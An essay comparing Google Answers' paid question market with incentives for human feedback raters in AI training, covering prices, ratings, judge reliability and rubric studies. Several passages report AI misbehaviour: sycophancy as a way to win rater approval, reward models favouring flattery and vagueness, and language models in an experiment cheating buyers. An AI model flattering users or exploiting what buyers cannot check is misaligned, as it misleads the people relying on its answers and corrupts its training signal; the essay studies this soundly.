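# What paid question answering markets reveal about incentive design for human feedback raters

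## Who asks, who answers, who judges and who pays

A paid question answering site is a market where one person posts a question with a price and a stranger earns the money by answering it. The best documented is Google Answers, which ran from April 2002 to the end of 2006. Its archive, including prices, tips and ratings, stayed public, and economists have used it to measure how money and reputation affected the answers.

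AI companies now run a similar market. They pay people, called raters or annotators, to read a language model's answers and say which is better, then use those judgments to train the model. The companies cannot see how carefully a rater reads, and a model rewarded for approval may learn to win it in ways that have little to do with being right. People who bought and sold answers on Google's site had versions of both problems. How much AI companies can learn from their experience depends on how closely the roles in the two markets match.

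### One question on Google Answers

*Information for Sale* (West 2002), a librarian's account of working for the site, reports that Google first tried the service in August 2001, when its own staff e-mailed replies for a flat $3. That version lasted about a day. For the 2002 version, Google recruited outsiders, whom it called Researchers. Applicants described themselves, answered some sample questions and signed a contract. For one sample question, they had to find the movies in which Elvis Presley plays a character who dies. This is harder than it looks because he dies on screen in one film but only wanders off to his death in another. Google was testing whether applicants could search and make sense of what they found, and it did not claim that they were experts in any subject. *Social Preferences?* (Regner 2009), an economic study of the complete archive, counts 571 answerers and 31,120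 askers over the life of the service.

In a 2005 field experiment reported in *Knowledge Market Design*, Chen, Ho and Kim (2008) offered $20 on Google Answers for an answer to the question "Does noise affect our ability to memorize facts and details?" The site accepted any price from $2 to $200 and charged a non-refundable $0.50 listing fee. Google's published advice was that a question at $2 to $5 should need no more than a single link or fact, that $20 to $50 typically meant at least half an hour of work, and that $200 bought four hours or more. The price was in effect a request for effort, but no rule obliged the answerer to put in the time.

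An answerer claimed a question by locking it, which shut out every other answerer for four hours, or for eight if the price was $100 or more. In the first months the lock lasted one hour, then two. Competition for questions could be fierce, and West saw colleagues lock a question before reading it to see whether they could answer it. The answerer could ask the asker for clarification before posting a reply. Any registered user could comment for free, and sometimes a comment answered the question before a paid answer arrived. Most questions never received a paid answer. Regner counts 57,833 answers to 146,656 questions. Unanswered questions expired after 30 days.

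When the answer on noise and memory arrives, the site charges the asker $20, of which $15 goes to the answerer and $5 to Google. The asker may add a tip, an option Google introduced six months after the launch. The answerer keeps all of it, so a $10 tip would raise the answerer's earnings from $15 to $25. The asker may also rate the answer from one to five stars. Anyone could look up an answerer's average rating, number of answers and number of refunds. Internet News' *Google Selling Answers* reports that Google described the stars at the launch as a way to track answerers and make sure they gave helpful service. West adds that an answerer could lose the job after too many low ratings.

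An unhappy asker could request more work, have the question posted again, or apply for a refund of everything except the listing fee. Accounts differ on who decided whether an answer was good enough. West calls the asker the final arbiter, and Google's help page, quoted by Search Engine Watch, let askers apply for a refund if they were unsatisfied "for any reason". But Edelman (2004), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, writes that payment was reversed only if Google's staff found the answer unacceptably poor under the site's rules. Google at first paid answerers even when the asker got a refund, but it had stopped by October 2002. Any asker could therefore apply and Google's staff decided, while the answerer, who had already done the work, risked going unpaid.

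### From a rater's label to a trained model

The AI companies use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Engineers start with a language model that can continue any text, and first train it on sample exchanges until it reliably answers questions.

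If that model answers the question about noise and memory twice, answer A might describe a few experiments and admit that the results vary with the kind of noise, while answer B might state flatly that noise ruins memory. A rater reads both and records which is better, and that record is a preference label. Some forms also let the rater say how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, though training often uses only the choice. The label is relative, so A can win even when both answers are wrong, as Lambert points out.

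The labels serve to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(r) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power r. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

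Training compares these predictions with the raters' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where the total penalty is small.

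In the last step, the language model answers a large stock of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers, because the reward model replaces the raters at this step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy whose score represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters used to judge it. If the raters leaned toward longer answers, length is part of the reward.

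The company pays for all this, often through a vendor that recruits and manages the raters. Lambert sketches a smaller contract in which the buyer pays about $500,000 for six weeks of work, delivered in weekly batches, and expects to throw out more of the early batches because of poor quality. Other AI models now judge many of the comparisons, and in mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer outright. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. How they balance it against labels from AI models is not public.

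### Two places for the rater

Raters resemble both the answerers and the askers on Google Answers. They sell judgments to the company, much as answerers sold research to askers. They also act as the customer, because their approval is the model's only reward for an answer. The label a rater sells is also that reward, so any flaw in the rater's work carries over to the reward.

| | Google Answers | Rater as answerer | Rater as asker |
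|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The asker | The company, which wants to know which answer is better | The rater, standing in for a user |
| Who answers | A screened answerer | The rater | The AI model |
| What the buyer gets | A researched text | A preference label | The model's answer |
| Who judges | The asker, with one to five stars | The company, by checking some of the labels | The rater |
| Who pays, and in what | The asker, in dollars | The company, in dollars | The rater, in approval that the reward model turns into a score |

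A rater is in a similar position to an answerer on Google Answers. Both can be subject to what economists call moral hazard, which arises when a paid worker can save effort because the payer cannot observe it. Edelman notes that neither Google nor the asker could see how long an answerer had worked. Regner concludes that the deal was open to moral hazard, since nobody could verify the effort on which the answer's value depended. An asker who paid for half an hour of work might get ten minutes. Still, the asker could read the answer, and a thin answer often looks thin. A preference label is a single letter that looks the same whether the rater spent five minutes checking claims or two seconds glancing at the layout.

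Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as a contract problem between the company and the rater. They do not assume bad faith, since tiredness or a lack of expertise is enough to produce poor labels. In their model, a rater judges some items with care and flips a coin on the rest. Careful raters in the example above choose A 73 percent of the time. If they take care over only half the items, that figure drops to about 62 percent. The score gap that fits those labels shrinks from 1 to about 0.47, so the reward model understates the difference between good and bad answers.

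A rater in a hurry may well do something less neutral than flipping a coin, such as picking the longer answer or the one with tidier formatting. The reward model will then learn that consistent preference as if it were a judgment of quality. The coin-flip model leaves out this possibility, which is probably more damaging than random choice.

Raters differ from answerers in a few ways. Many questions on Google Answers had a correct answer, even if it was hard to find. Preference labels usually have no "true label", as Liu and colleagues stress, because two careful people may prefer different answers. A rater who disagrees with everyone else may therefore be careless or may simply have other tastes. An asker also read the one answer he or she had bought, while a company buys labels in bulk and inspects only a sample. Its other evidence is the behavior of the finished model, which comes late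 and reflects the combined work of all the raters.

### Answers that the buyer cannot check

Hidden effort would matter less if the buyer could judge the quality of the finished product. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can do this. Shoppers can examine clothes before they pay, but they have to drink a wine to find out how good it is. With other goods, which Darby and Karni named credence goods in 1973, the buyer may never find out and has to take the quality on trust.

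The usual example is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a mechanic can cheat: repairing too little, repairing more than the car needs, or charging for work that was never done. An owner whose car runs again cannot tell whether the repair was necessary.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses of the term "credence good". In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs but can observe the result, like a car owner who needs a repair. In the second, the buyer knows exactly what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it, like someone who buys tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. A paid answer mostly fits the second sense. The asker wants the truth about noise and memory, but a wrong answer with good prose and a few links reads much like a right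 one. To check it, the asker would have to redo the research that the $20 was meant to save.

Some answers are easier for the asker to check than others. One user of Google Answers wanted to know who had won two races at Belmont Park on a certain day in 1990, which the user could check in an old newspaper. West describes a harder case, in which an asker offered $4 for the exact source of a quotation commonly attributed to a certain author. West searched at length, found only that Bartlett's had dropped the line from its later editions, and reported that she could not verify the attribution. The asker replied that "attributed" meant the author had said it, and gave her one star. This is a single story, and West tells it as the aggrieved party. But a report that no answer exists is among the hardest for a buyer to judge, because the answerer may simply not have looked.

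Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compared two rules for sellers in laboratory markets with 936 participants. Under liability, the seller had to supply something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see what the seller had supplied, and the seller could charge only for that. Liability made the market work much better, while verifiability had little effect. Google's refund looks like a form of liability, but it applied only if the asker noticed a fault, and buyers of credence goods often fail to notice faults.

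Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the same theory to language models because users often cannot evaluate the expertise they get from them. In his experiments, an expert learns whether a buyer has a big or a small problem, then picks a treatment and a price. When language models played both sides, those in the expert's role consistently tried to cheat the buyer, though they did so less once Erlei wrote a concern for others into their objectives. A game with treatments and profits is quite different from a chat with a language model, but in both the seller may know more than the buyer can check.

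### The rater as asker

In training, the model supplies the answer and the rater's approval takes the place of payment. The model has no free time to protect and does not skimp the way a tired answerer might, so moral hazard in the strict sense does not carry over. The credence problem remains, because training reinforces whatever raters approved of, and raters can approve only of what they can see. One way for a model to do well under such a rule is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

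Raters are unusual customers, though, because they usually did not ask the question and do not spend their own money. The person who asked about noise and memory knew what the answer was for, perhaps an essay or an argument with a neighbor, and could tell the answerer, while a rater has to guess. Google advised askers to pay what the information was worth to them, so the price reflected how much they needed the answer, and they had money at stake in its quality. A rater who chooses the worse of two model answers loses nothing unless the company happens to check that label.

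The most serious difference is that raters seldom use the answer. Someone who buys computer code runs it and finds out whether it works, which makes the code an experience good for that buyer. For a rater who only reads the code and never finds out, it is a credence good. The same goes for a recipe or travel directions. Where askers' ratings on Google Answers reflected some experience of using the answer, a rater's label may reflect only its appearance. This is a reason to expect approval to be a weaker guide to quality in AI training than it was in the market.

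Ordinary chatbot users come closer to the askers in paid question answering markets. They click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies to their own question, and they may then use the answer. But they don't set a price for the question, and Lambert notes that some companies may use such clicks only to compare models, not to train them.

It may also help if the rater is not the person who asked the question. West's $4 customer wanted a particular answer and punished her for not giving it. A rater with no stake in the quotation would have had less reason to do so. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy, and credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. In an early system at the AI company Anthropic, the same person did both, holding a conversation with the model and choosing between two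 replies. Splitting the jobs has a practical drawback, because the person writing the prompts would have to wait for someone else to choose a reply before continuing the conversation.

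## Two measures of a good answer: asker satisfaction and trained judges

Economists who studied Google Answers had to decide whose opinion of an answer to use. Edelman and Regner relied on the asker's stars and tips. Chen and colleagues could not do that in their field experiment because the askers were their own research assistants, so they hired outsiders to judge the answers. Human feedback raters are also hired outsiders, but they often give one overall verdict, as askers do.

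### What the stars recorded

A satisfaction rating, from one star for "poor" to five for "great", had to cover accuracy, thoroughness, speed and manners all at once.

Rating was optional, and after the site began allowing tips, askers rated 32,429 of 51,445 answers, or 63 percent. Regner finds that askers were more likely to leave a rating if they had posted many questions or if the answerer had added a clarification. Askers also had to rate an answer before they could tip. The ratings therefore come disproportionately from regular customers and from people pleased enough to tip. The unrated answers may include many that left the asker indifferent.

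Most of the ratings are at or near the top of the scale. In Regner's data for the period with tips, the mean is 4.66 and the median is 5, so at least half of the rated answers got full marks. In Edelman's data, which end in November 2003, 97 percent of ratings are 4 or higher. Ratings this concentrated can help identify a bad answer, but they do little to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

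To find out what askers valued, Edelman collected more than 40,000 questions and answers. He estimated how ratings and tips varied with three things that software can count: the answer's length, its number of links, and the minutes it took to arrive. An extra 1,000 characters, roughly 170 words, was associated with about $0.12 more in tips and a 0.08 percentage point higher chance of a rating of 4 or higher. The average tip was about $1.37, counting answers that got none.

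Links also seemed to help, but long answers tend to contain many links. Edelman found that each extra link was associated with about 5 cents more in tips, but only 1.5 cents after he controlled for length. The effect of links on ratings disappeared after the same adjustment. Askers who had waited longer were less likely to give the top rating.

The tips are better evidence than the ratings here. Edelman lists 24,225 ratings for 24,290 answers, which is hard to reconcile with Regner's complete archive, where 63 percent of answers were rated. Some of Edelman's figures may be the answerer's average rating, which the site displayed, rather than the asker's rating of that answer. If so, they would obscure any link between an answer and the rating listed for it.

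Edelman's $0.12 estimate does not control for the price of the question. Expensive questions got longer answers, and Regner shows that they also got bigger tips, so part of the apparent reward for length may be an effect of price. Regner therefore divides the word count by the price, and finds that answers with more words per dollar still got higher ratings and were more likely to earn a tip.

Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from Yahoo! Answers, a free site where askers chose a best answer from the replies. Length alone predicted the chosen answer about 62 percent of the time, modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

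Askers may have had good reasons to like long answers, since a two-line reply often leaves something out. But *Predictors of high‐quality answers*, an analysis of 1,600 questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers, found that high quality was strongly associated with features such as completeness and accuracy, and only weakly with length. Askers can see an answer's length even when they cannot check its accuracy.

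### Eight judges for every answer

Chen and colleagues recruited as judges sixteen graduate students at the University of Michigan who had taken a course in reference work, which means finding sources for library users. Each student on the course answered 12 to 15 real questions sent to the Internet Public Library, a free online service. The judges therefore knew what a competent search looks like, but they were not subject experts. Most had studied the humanities, while the questions ranged from retirement plans to the effect of light on bacteria.

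The judges scored 200 answers. The researchers had bought 75 in the experiment and drew the other 125 at random from about 10,000 questions they had downloaded from the public archive. Each judge scored 100 answers, and each answer received eight independent scores.

In a training session, the judges scored two practice answers and explained their scores to one another. The researchers wanted each judge to become aware of their own scale and did not push the group toward a consensus. The judges' written instructions said there was no single correct way to rate an answer.

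For the real answers, a judge first rated the difficulty of the question from 1 to 5. Seven statements about the answer followed, each with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- It answers the question that the asker posed.
- It is thorough and deals with every part of the question.
- Its sources are credible and authoritative.
- Its links lead to relevant pages.
- It summarizes the information in its sources.
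- It contains only pertinent information.
- It is clear and well organized.

The judge scored overall quality from 1 to 5 only after rating specific aspects of the answer. Chen and colleagues took this order from research on peer review, in which reviewers of psychology manuscripts agreed more about overall quality if they had first rated specific aspects. The web form rejected incomplete sets of scores.

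The researchers removed the price, the answerer's name and the answerer's reputation score. They also removed the question number, because a judge could have used it to look up the asker's stars. Each judge saw the answers in a different random order, so that the same answers were not always rated last, when judges might be tired or stricter. To limit fatigue, judges could rate no more than 25 answers a day. They earned a flat $15 an hour, so they had no reason to rush.

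The judges still worked faster than the researchers expected. According to the instructions, careful rating would take 7 to 10 minutes per answer, but the judges rated 100 answers in five sessions of at most two hours, or no more than six minutes per answer. At that pace, their pay came to at most $12 for all eight verdicts on an answer. Chen and colleagues had offered $20 or $30 for each answer they bought, so judging an answer this thoroughly cost a substantial part of the price of buying one.

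### How much the judges agreed

Chen and colleagues measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from judges scoring the same answer differently. For overall quality, it was 0.77 in the set that contained the experiment's own answers and 0.72 in the other set. By the convention they cite, values above 0.75 are excellent and values from 0.40 to 0.75 are fair to good. The measure ignores uniform harshness, so it does not fall if one judge scores every answer a point below the other judges.

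These figures describe the combined verdict of eight people. A standard result, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of one judge (r₁) from that of eight (r₈):

r₁ = r₈ / (8 − 7 × r₈)

With r₈ at 0.77, r₁ is about 0.30, and with r₈ at 0.72 it is about 0.24. Roughly three quarters of the variation in one judge's scores therefore did not reflect differences that the judges as a group could see, even though the judges were trained, supervised and given a detailed form. Averaging over eight judges produced a usable measure because their personal quirks largely canceled out. A company that buys a single label for each pair of model answers can't average across judges for that pair, though its reward model can average over many different pairs.

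The seven statements added little to the final score. Their sum correlated with the overall score at between 0.74 and 0.95, depending on the judge, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the two measured something very similar. They then used only the overall score, taking the median of the eight. The statements may still have helped by making the judges look at sources and links before choosing a score, but the experiment cannot show this because every judge filled in the same form.

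### Did askers and judges agree?

Chen and colleagues used the 125 answers from the archive to compare their judges with real askers. They fitted a line predicting the judges' median score from the asker's rating, and reported a slope of 0.847 and an R-squared of 0.93. They concluded that the judges were harsher than the askers, perhaps because of the judges' training. R-squared is normally the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so 0.93 looks like almost perfect agreement.

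It probably is nothing of the kind. Such a line usually has a constant, which lets it cross the vertical axis wherever the data suggest, and Chen and colleagues mention none. Without a constant, the line has to pass through zero, and R-squared becomes

R² = (Σxy)² / (Σx² × Σy²)

where x is the asker's rating of an answer and y is the judges' score. This number is high for almost any two sets of scores that stay well above zero, whether or not they rise and fall together.

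Suppose the askers' ratings had the mean of 4.66 and standard deviation of 0.68 that Regner reports, and the judges' scores had a mean of 4.03 and a standard deviation of 0.93 but were unrelated to the askers' ratings. The formula then gives an R-squared of 0.93 and a slope of 0.847, so two unrelated sets of scores could have produced exactly the published result.

The regression line probably had no constant, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues read the slope as proof that the judges gave lower scores on average, which follows only if the line starts from zero. Second, an ordinary R-squared of 0.93 would be higher than the judges' reliability of 0.72 to 0.77, which is implausible because askers could not predict the noise in the judges' scores. The regression therefore supports the claim that judges scored about 15 percent lower than askers, but it does not show whether they liked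 the same answers.

Studies of health questions on Yahoo! Answers suggest that the two measures overlap only partly. In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of the site rated 400 answers on ten criteria, including accuracy. The nurses' and librarians' scores did not differ significantly, but both groups scored the answers lower than the users did on most criteria. It is mildly reassuring about the Michigan judges that people trained in finding information were about as strict as people trained in the subject.

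In *Quality and clarity of health information on QandA sites* (2018), nurses and library professionals judged 238 answers in English and Chinese and found 46 percent of them poor. Only 60 percent of the answers that users had chosen as best matched the professionals' choices. The researchers suspect that users were partly rewarding emotional support, which many of the answers mixed with medical information. A frightened person may reasonably value sympathy, but a sympathetic answer can still be medically wrong. Health questions on a free site are a hard case, and people who paid for answers on other topics, such as $20 for the history of the Easter rabbit, may have chosen better.

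Neither the stars nor the Michigan scores directly measure whether an answer is true. None of the seven statements covers factual accuracy. The closest is about whether the sources are credible, and an answerer can misreport a credible source. A judge with six minutes could open a link or two but could not repeat half an hour of research. An answer claiming that noise always ruins memory could have done well on nearly every item if it linked to a good university page on the subject. Professionals did rate accuracy in the health studies, but their ratings were opinions, not the results of a check.

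### What AI raters respond to

A preference label is an overall verdict, like the judges' last score, and single labels are noisy too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how AI models should use what they remember about a person, reports a small test in which ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

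If each participant had a fixed preference and recorded it correctly with probability p on each occasion, the two choices would match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A p of 0.8 gives 0.68. By this rough estimate, which ignores the option to call the answers about the same, one label in five contradicted the participant's own preference. The "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Training that ignores the strength of a preference gives both kinds of label the same weight.

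Random rating errors matter less than a consistent preference for the wrong thing, and the most direct way to look for such a preference is to plant errors in the answers. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers and changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer of each pair. They tried to keep the style unchanged and corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. Three human raters then said which answer they preferred.

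The raters called 18 percent of the pairs a tie. When they did choose, they picked the more accurate answer about 77 percent of the time, so they were right on about 63 percent of all pairs and wrong on 19 percent. These figures overstate how often raters noticed the planted error, because a rater who misses it still has an even chance of picking the right answer. If raters who noticed an error always chose against it, they noticed it in only about 54 percent of the pairs on which they chose, and decided the other 46 percent on some other basis.

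*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rate from a smaller test. Human raters called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In 41 of the other 57 (72 percent, with a margin of error from 59 to 82 percent), they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. An AI model assigned those scores, so some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes rather than the raters'.

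Both tests suggest that overall preference follows accuracy to a fair degree. When a label depends on something other than accuracy, that other factor matters more in training than it did in the market. On Google Answers, an answerer earned a few cents by padding a reply. If raters who miss an error fall back on length, their preference for longer answers can affect every answer the model gives.

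Researchers can test style in the same way as accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to show more of one feature, such as structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery, and recorded how often people and models preferred the altered version. People chose the flattering answers only about half the time, so they showed no clear preference for flattery. AI models acting as judges chose them 75 to 85 percent of the time. Reward models also liked jargon and vagueness more than people did. Reward models' preferences were closest to people's on structure, such as lists and headings, where the gap was still about 15 percentage points.

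So a reward model can add its own style bias to that of its human raters. It can exaggerate a mild preference in the labels, or learn one that the raters would reject if asked. This is also a reason against simply replacing human raters with AI judges, at least where judges could mistake style for substance.

Ordinary users put the answers to use, which should give them an advantage over raters, but *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on how much this helps. In the study, 162 people worked with one of six language models on three tasks (recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter, and inventing funny acronyms). Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who thought they had a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of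 7, compared with 4.79 for those who thought they had a worse one.

The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model a person actually had, not on the description. But changes in people's ratings followed whether the model had met expectations and how confident people had become in working with it, each with a standardized effect between 0.36 and 0.50. The effects of work quality on these changes were −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

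These were ratings of a model as a whole, and two of the three tasks had no right answer, so the result may not carry over to someone who runs code and sees it fail. The setup does resemble Google Answers, where askers had seen the answerer's average rating before they read the answer. Chen and colleagues hid that information from their judges, and AI companies can easily do the same by not telling raters which model wrote which answer.

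### Scoring guides and expert raters

An obvious remedy is to give raters a list of things to check, as the Michigan judges had. AI researchers call such a list a rubric. Many of them drop the overall verdict, which Chen and colleagues kept, and add up the points for the separate items instead.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to judge AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. The researchers prompted one AI model to write answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order in advance. The lawyers scored some answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written for the task and that deducted points for invented or irrelevant material. They also compared pairs of answers and chose the better one in each.

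The overall comparisons matched the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also took less than half the time. A single comparison favored the answer from the higher level only 67 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the rubric. The comparisons reached 0.908 by pooling about 51 of them per task, much as the Michigan scores became reliable by pooling eight judges.

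This is a serious result against rubrics, but it does not isolate the effect of the list of items. The lawyers who used a rubric scored each answer on its own, while the others compared two answers side by side, and people are generally better at comparing two things than at scoring one. A fairer test of the list would have lawyers compare two answers item by item. The intended ranking of the answers was also based on the prompts, not on a check of the law. If the better prompts mainly produced more polished documents, the overall comparisons would have rewarded polish.

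Yang and colleagues also point to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the score for every item. This could explain why scores on the seven statements in Michigan agreed so closely with the overall score. A judge who liked an answer may have found its sources more credible. In that case, a longer list of statements gives the company little extra information.

Evidence is mixed on whether rubrics improve AI judges. *ResearchQA* (2025), a collection of research questions from 75 fields, found that rubrics brought AI judges closer to the preferences of human experts. Experts agreed with one another 84 percent of the time, and the best AI judge's agreement with them was 12.7 percentage points lower than that without a rubric and 9.6 points lower with one. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that had been rewritten to be clearer. On a set of text summaries,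 the rewritten rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with human experts.

The way item scores are combined can also lower agreement between AI judges and people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found this effect with a cautious rule that prefers one answer over another only if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one.

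None of these experiments shows whether a list helps human raters catch false statements. A company could find out cheaply by repeating the planted-error test with two groups of raters and asking only one group to check the names, numbers and dates before choosing. The list would need questions about facts, which the Michigan form lacked.

Experts know more than other raters, but they also disagree with each other, and how much depends on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies to people who had sought emotional support from a language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said. With so few replies, the true value of the 0.40 figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

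## Price: what paying more changed

Google advised its customers that the more they paid, the more time an answerer would probably spend on their question. Chen and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether this was true and whether the extra work improved the answers. They concluded that higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones. If the same holds for raters, an AI company that pays them more may get slower work without getting better labels.

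The data support a weaker conclusion. A price can affect whether a question gets an answer, who answers it, and how hard that person works. The experiment mainly tested the effect on effort, and it was too small to show much even about that. The evidence that money draws people to a question is somewhat better.

### One hundred library questions

Chen and colleagues took their questions from the Internet Public Library, whose volunteers had recorded the time they spent on each answer since fall 2003. The researchers wanted open-ended questions for which more work would produce a better answer. For example, they thought an answerer could find something on women's rights in Afghanistan in 20 minutes or spend five hours finding and sorting the material.

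The researchers first picked questions that had taken the volunteers about an hour. Research assistants then searched for the answers, and the researchers dropped any question that took the assistants less than ten minutes or more than thirty. The web had grown so quickly that a search that took an hour in 2003 might take five minutes in 2005.

The assistants posted 100 questions between July and December 2005. They offered $20 for 25 of the questions, $30 for another 25, and $20 plus a promised $10 tip for the remaining 50. Each day's batch contained one question from each pay scheme, and every question came from a new user name so answerers could not recognize a regular customer. After subtracting Google's cut and allowing for the usual small chance of a tip, an answerer could expect to earn $15.56 from a $20 question with no promised tip and $23.06 from a $30 one.

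Answerers replied to 76 of the 100 questions. The researchers left out one reply that only referred to the free comments under the question. Of the other 75 answers, 17 came from the plain $20 questions, 23 from the $30 questions and 35 from the questions with a promised tip. The trained judges scored these answers without seeing the price.

Chen and colleagues used word count as a proxy for effort. To check this, the assistants asked 14 answerers how much time they had spent. The correlation between reported time and word count was 0.635, but with only 14 answers the true figure could be from about 0.16 to 0.87. The answerers were also reporting their time to a customer, so they had some reason to overstate it.

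### What "longer, but not better" rests on

The researchers analyzed the 75 answers from the experiment and 125 they had drawn from Google's public archive. They estimated how word count and judged quality changed with price, holding constant the tip and the answerer's reputation score and experience. Standard errors are in brackets, and the quality column is in standard deviations of the model's underlying quality scale.

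| Answers | Who set the price | Extra words per extra dollar | Change in judged quality per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 from the experiment | The researchers | 7.5 (23.0) | −0.035 (0.035) |
| 125 from the archive | Ordinary askers | 13.1 (2.5) | −0.000 (0.002) |
| All 200 | Both | 12.6 (2.1) | −0.001 (0.002) |

In the experiment, price had no statistically significant effect on answer length. The estimate is imprecise. The true effect could be anything from 38 fewer words per dollar to 53 more, so raising the price from $20 to $30 might have shortened the average answer by almost 400 words or lengthened it by more than 500. The $30 answers would have needed to be about 645 words longer than the $20 answers for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect.

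The "longer" in the headline therefore comes from the archive. IGERT's *Price-based online knowledge markets*, a summary of the project's achievements, calls the study a randomized field experiment. That describes the 75 answers, but not the 125 archived answers that produced the length effect. Askers in the archive chose their own prices, and Google had told them to pay at least $50 for a complex question with several parts. Such a question needs a longer answer at any price. Some, and possibly all, of the 13 words per dollar may reflect the complexity of the questions rather than the price.

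The same problem could hide an improvement in quality. If askers offer more for hard questions, and hard questions tend to get worse answers, the data could show no effect of price even if paying more improved the answers. The Michigan judges had rated the difficulty of every question, so Chen and colleagues could have adjusted for it, but these estimates don't include that adjustment.

In the experiment, where question difficulty should have been roughly equal across pay schemes, the $30 answers scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the $20 answers. The margin of error runs from a full standard deviation worse to a third of one better, so a large improvement is unlikely, at least among the questions that got an answer, but a small one is possible. The archive estimate is far more precise because prices there varied much more. It implies that an extra $100 changed quality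 by no more than about 0.4 of a standard deviation in either direction, but it could be biased if prices partly reflected how hard the questions were.

All these figures are from the 2008 draft of the paper. In the abstract of the version published in 2010, Chen and colleagues report the same main result and add that it highlights "the limitation of monetary incentives". The numbers in the draft support only the more modest conclusion that paying $30 instead of $20 produced no detectable improvement in the answers.

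The experiment found no clear increase in answer length at higher prices, but Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why paying more might produce longer answers of the same quality. An answerer who feels that a generous price deserves more effort, but doesn't know how to improve the answer, can at least write more. This is plausible, and an asker who has paid $100 may well be disappointed by a two-paragraph answer, even an excellent one.

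### The case that paying more works

*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008), another field study from the same period, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared replies from several free and paid services and reported that answers on Google's site were typically better than those on the free sites, and that paying more led to better outcomes.

The University of Minnesota's news release, *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), says the researchers posted 126 questions, such as how best to barbecue spare ribs and which actress spoke the first female line in a talking movie. A panel judged the replies. The best answers came from Google Answers at prices of $10 or more, and they were long and detailed, with many links. At $3, Google's answerers did no better than the unpaid users of Yahoo! Answers, who did better than reference librarians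 and an "ask-an-expert" site.

These groups were small too. The release mentions at least five combinations of site and price, so the groups averaged about 25 questions or fewer. But the prices differed by a much larger ratio than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since $10 is more than three times $3, while $30 is only 1.5 times $20.

Evidence from a third market, Mahalo Answers, falls somewhere in between. The site opened in December 2008 and let askers choose whether to offer money, starting at one dollar. Anyone could answer, and the person whose answer the asker chose as best collected the reward. In *Why Pay?*, Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010) drew a random sample of 400 questions with rewards. Most of the rewards were tiny: 235 questions offered $1, 104 offered $2 or $3, and 61 offered more.

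Unlike Chen and colleagues, they adjusted for difficulty. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated how hard each question would be for an average high school graduate. The adjustment mattered because, on Mahalo, a question rated one standard deviation harder had nearly five times the odds of carrying a higher reward, and its best answer was 24 percentage points less likely to receive a good rating. The same pattern could have masked a benefit of price in Google's archive, where nobody adjusted for difficulty.

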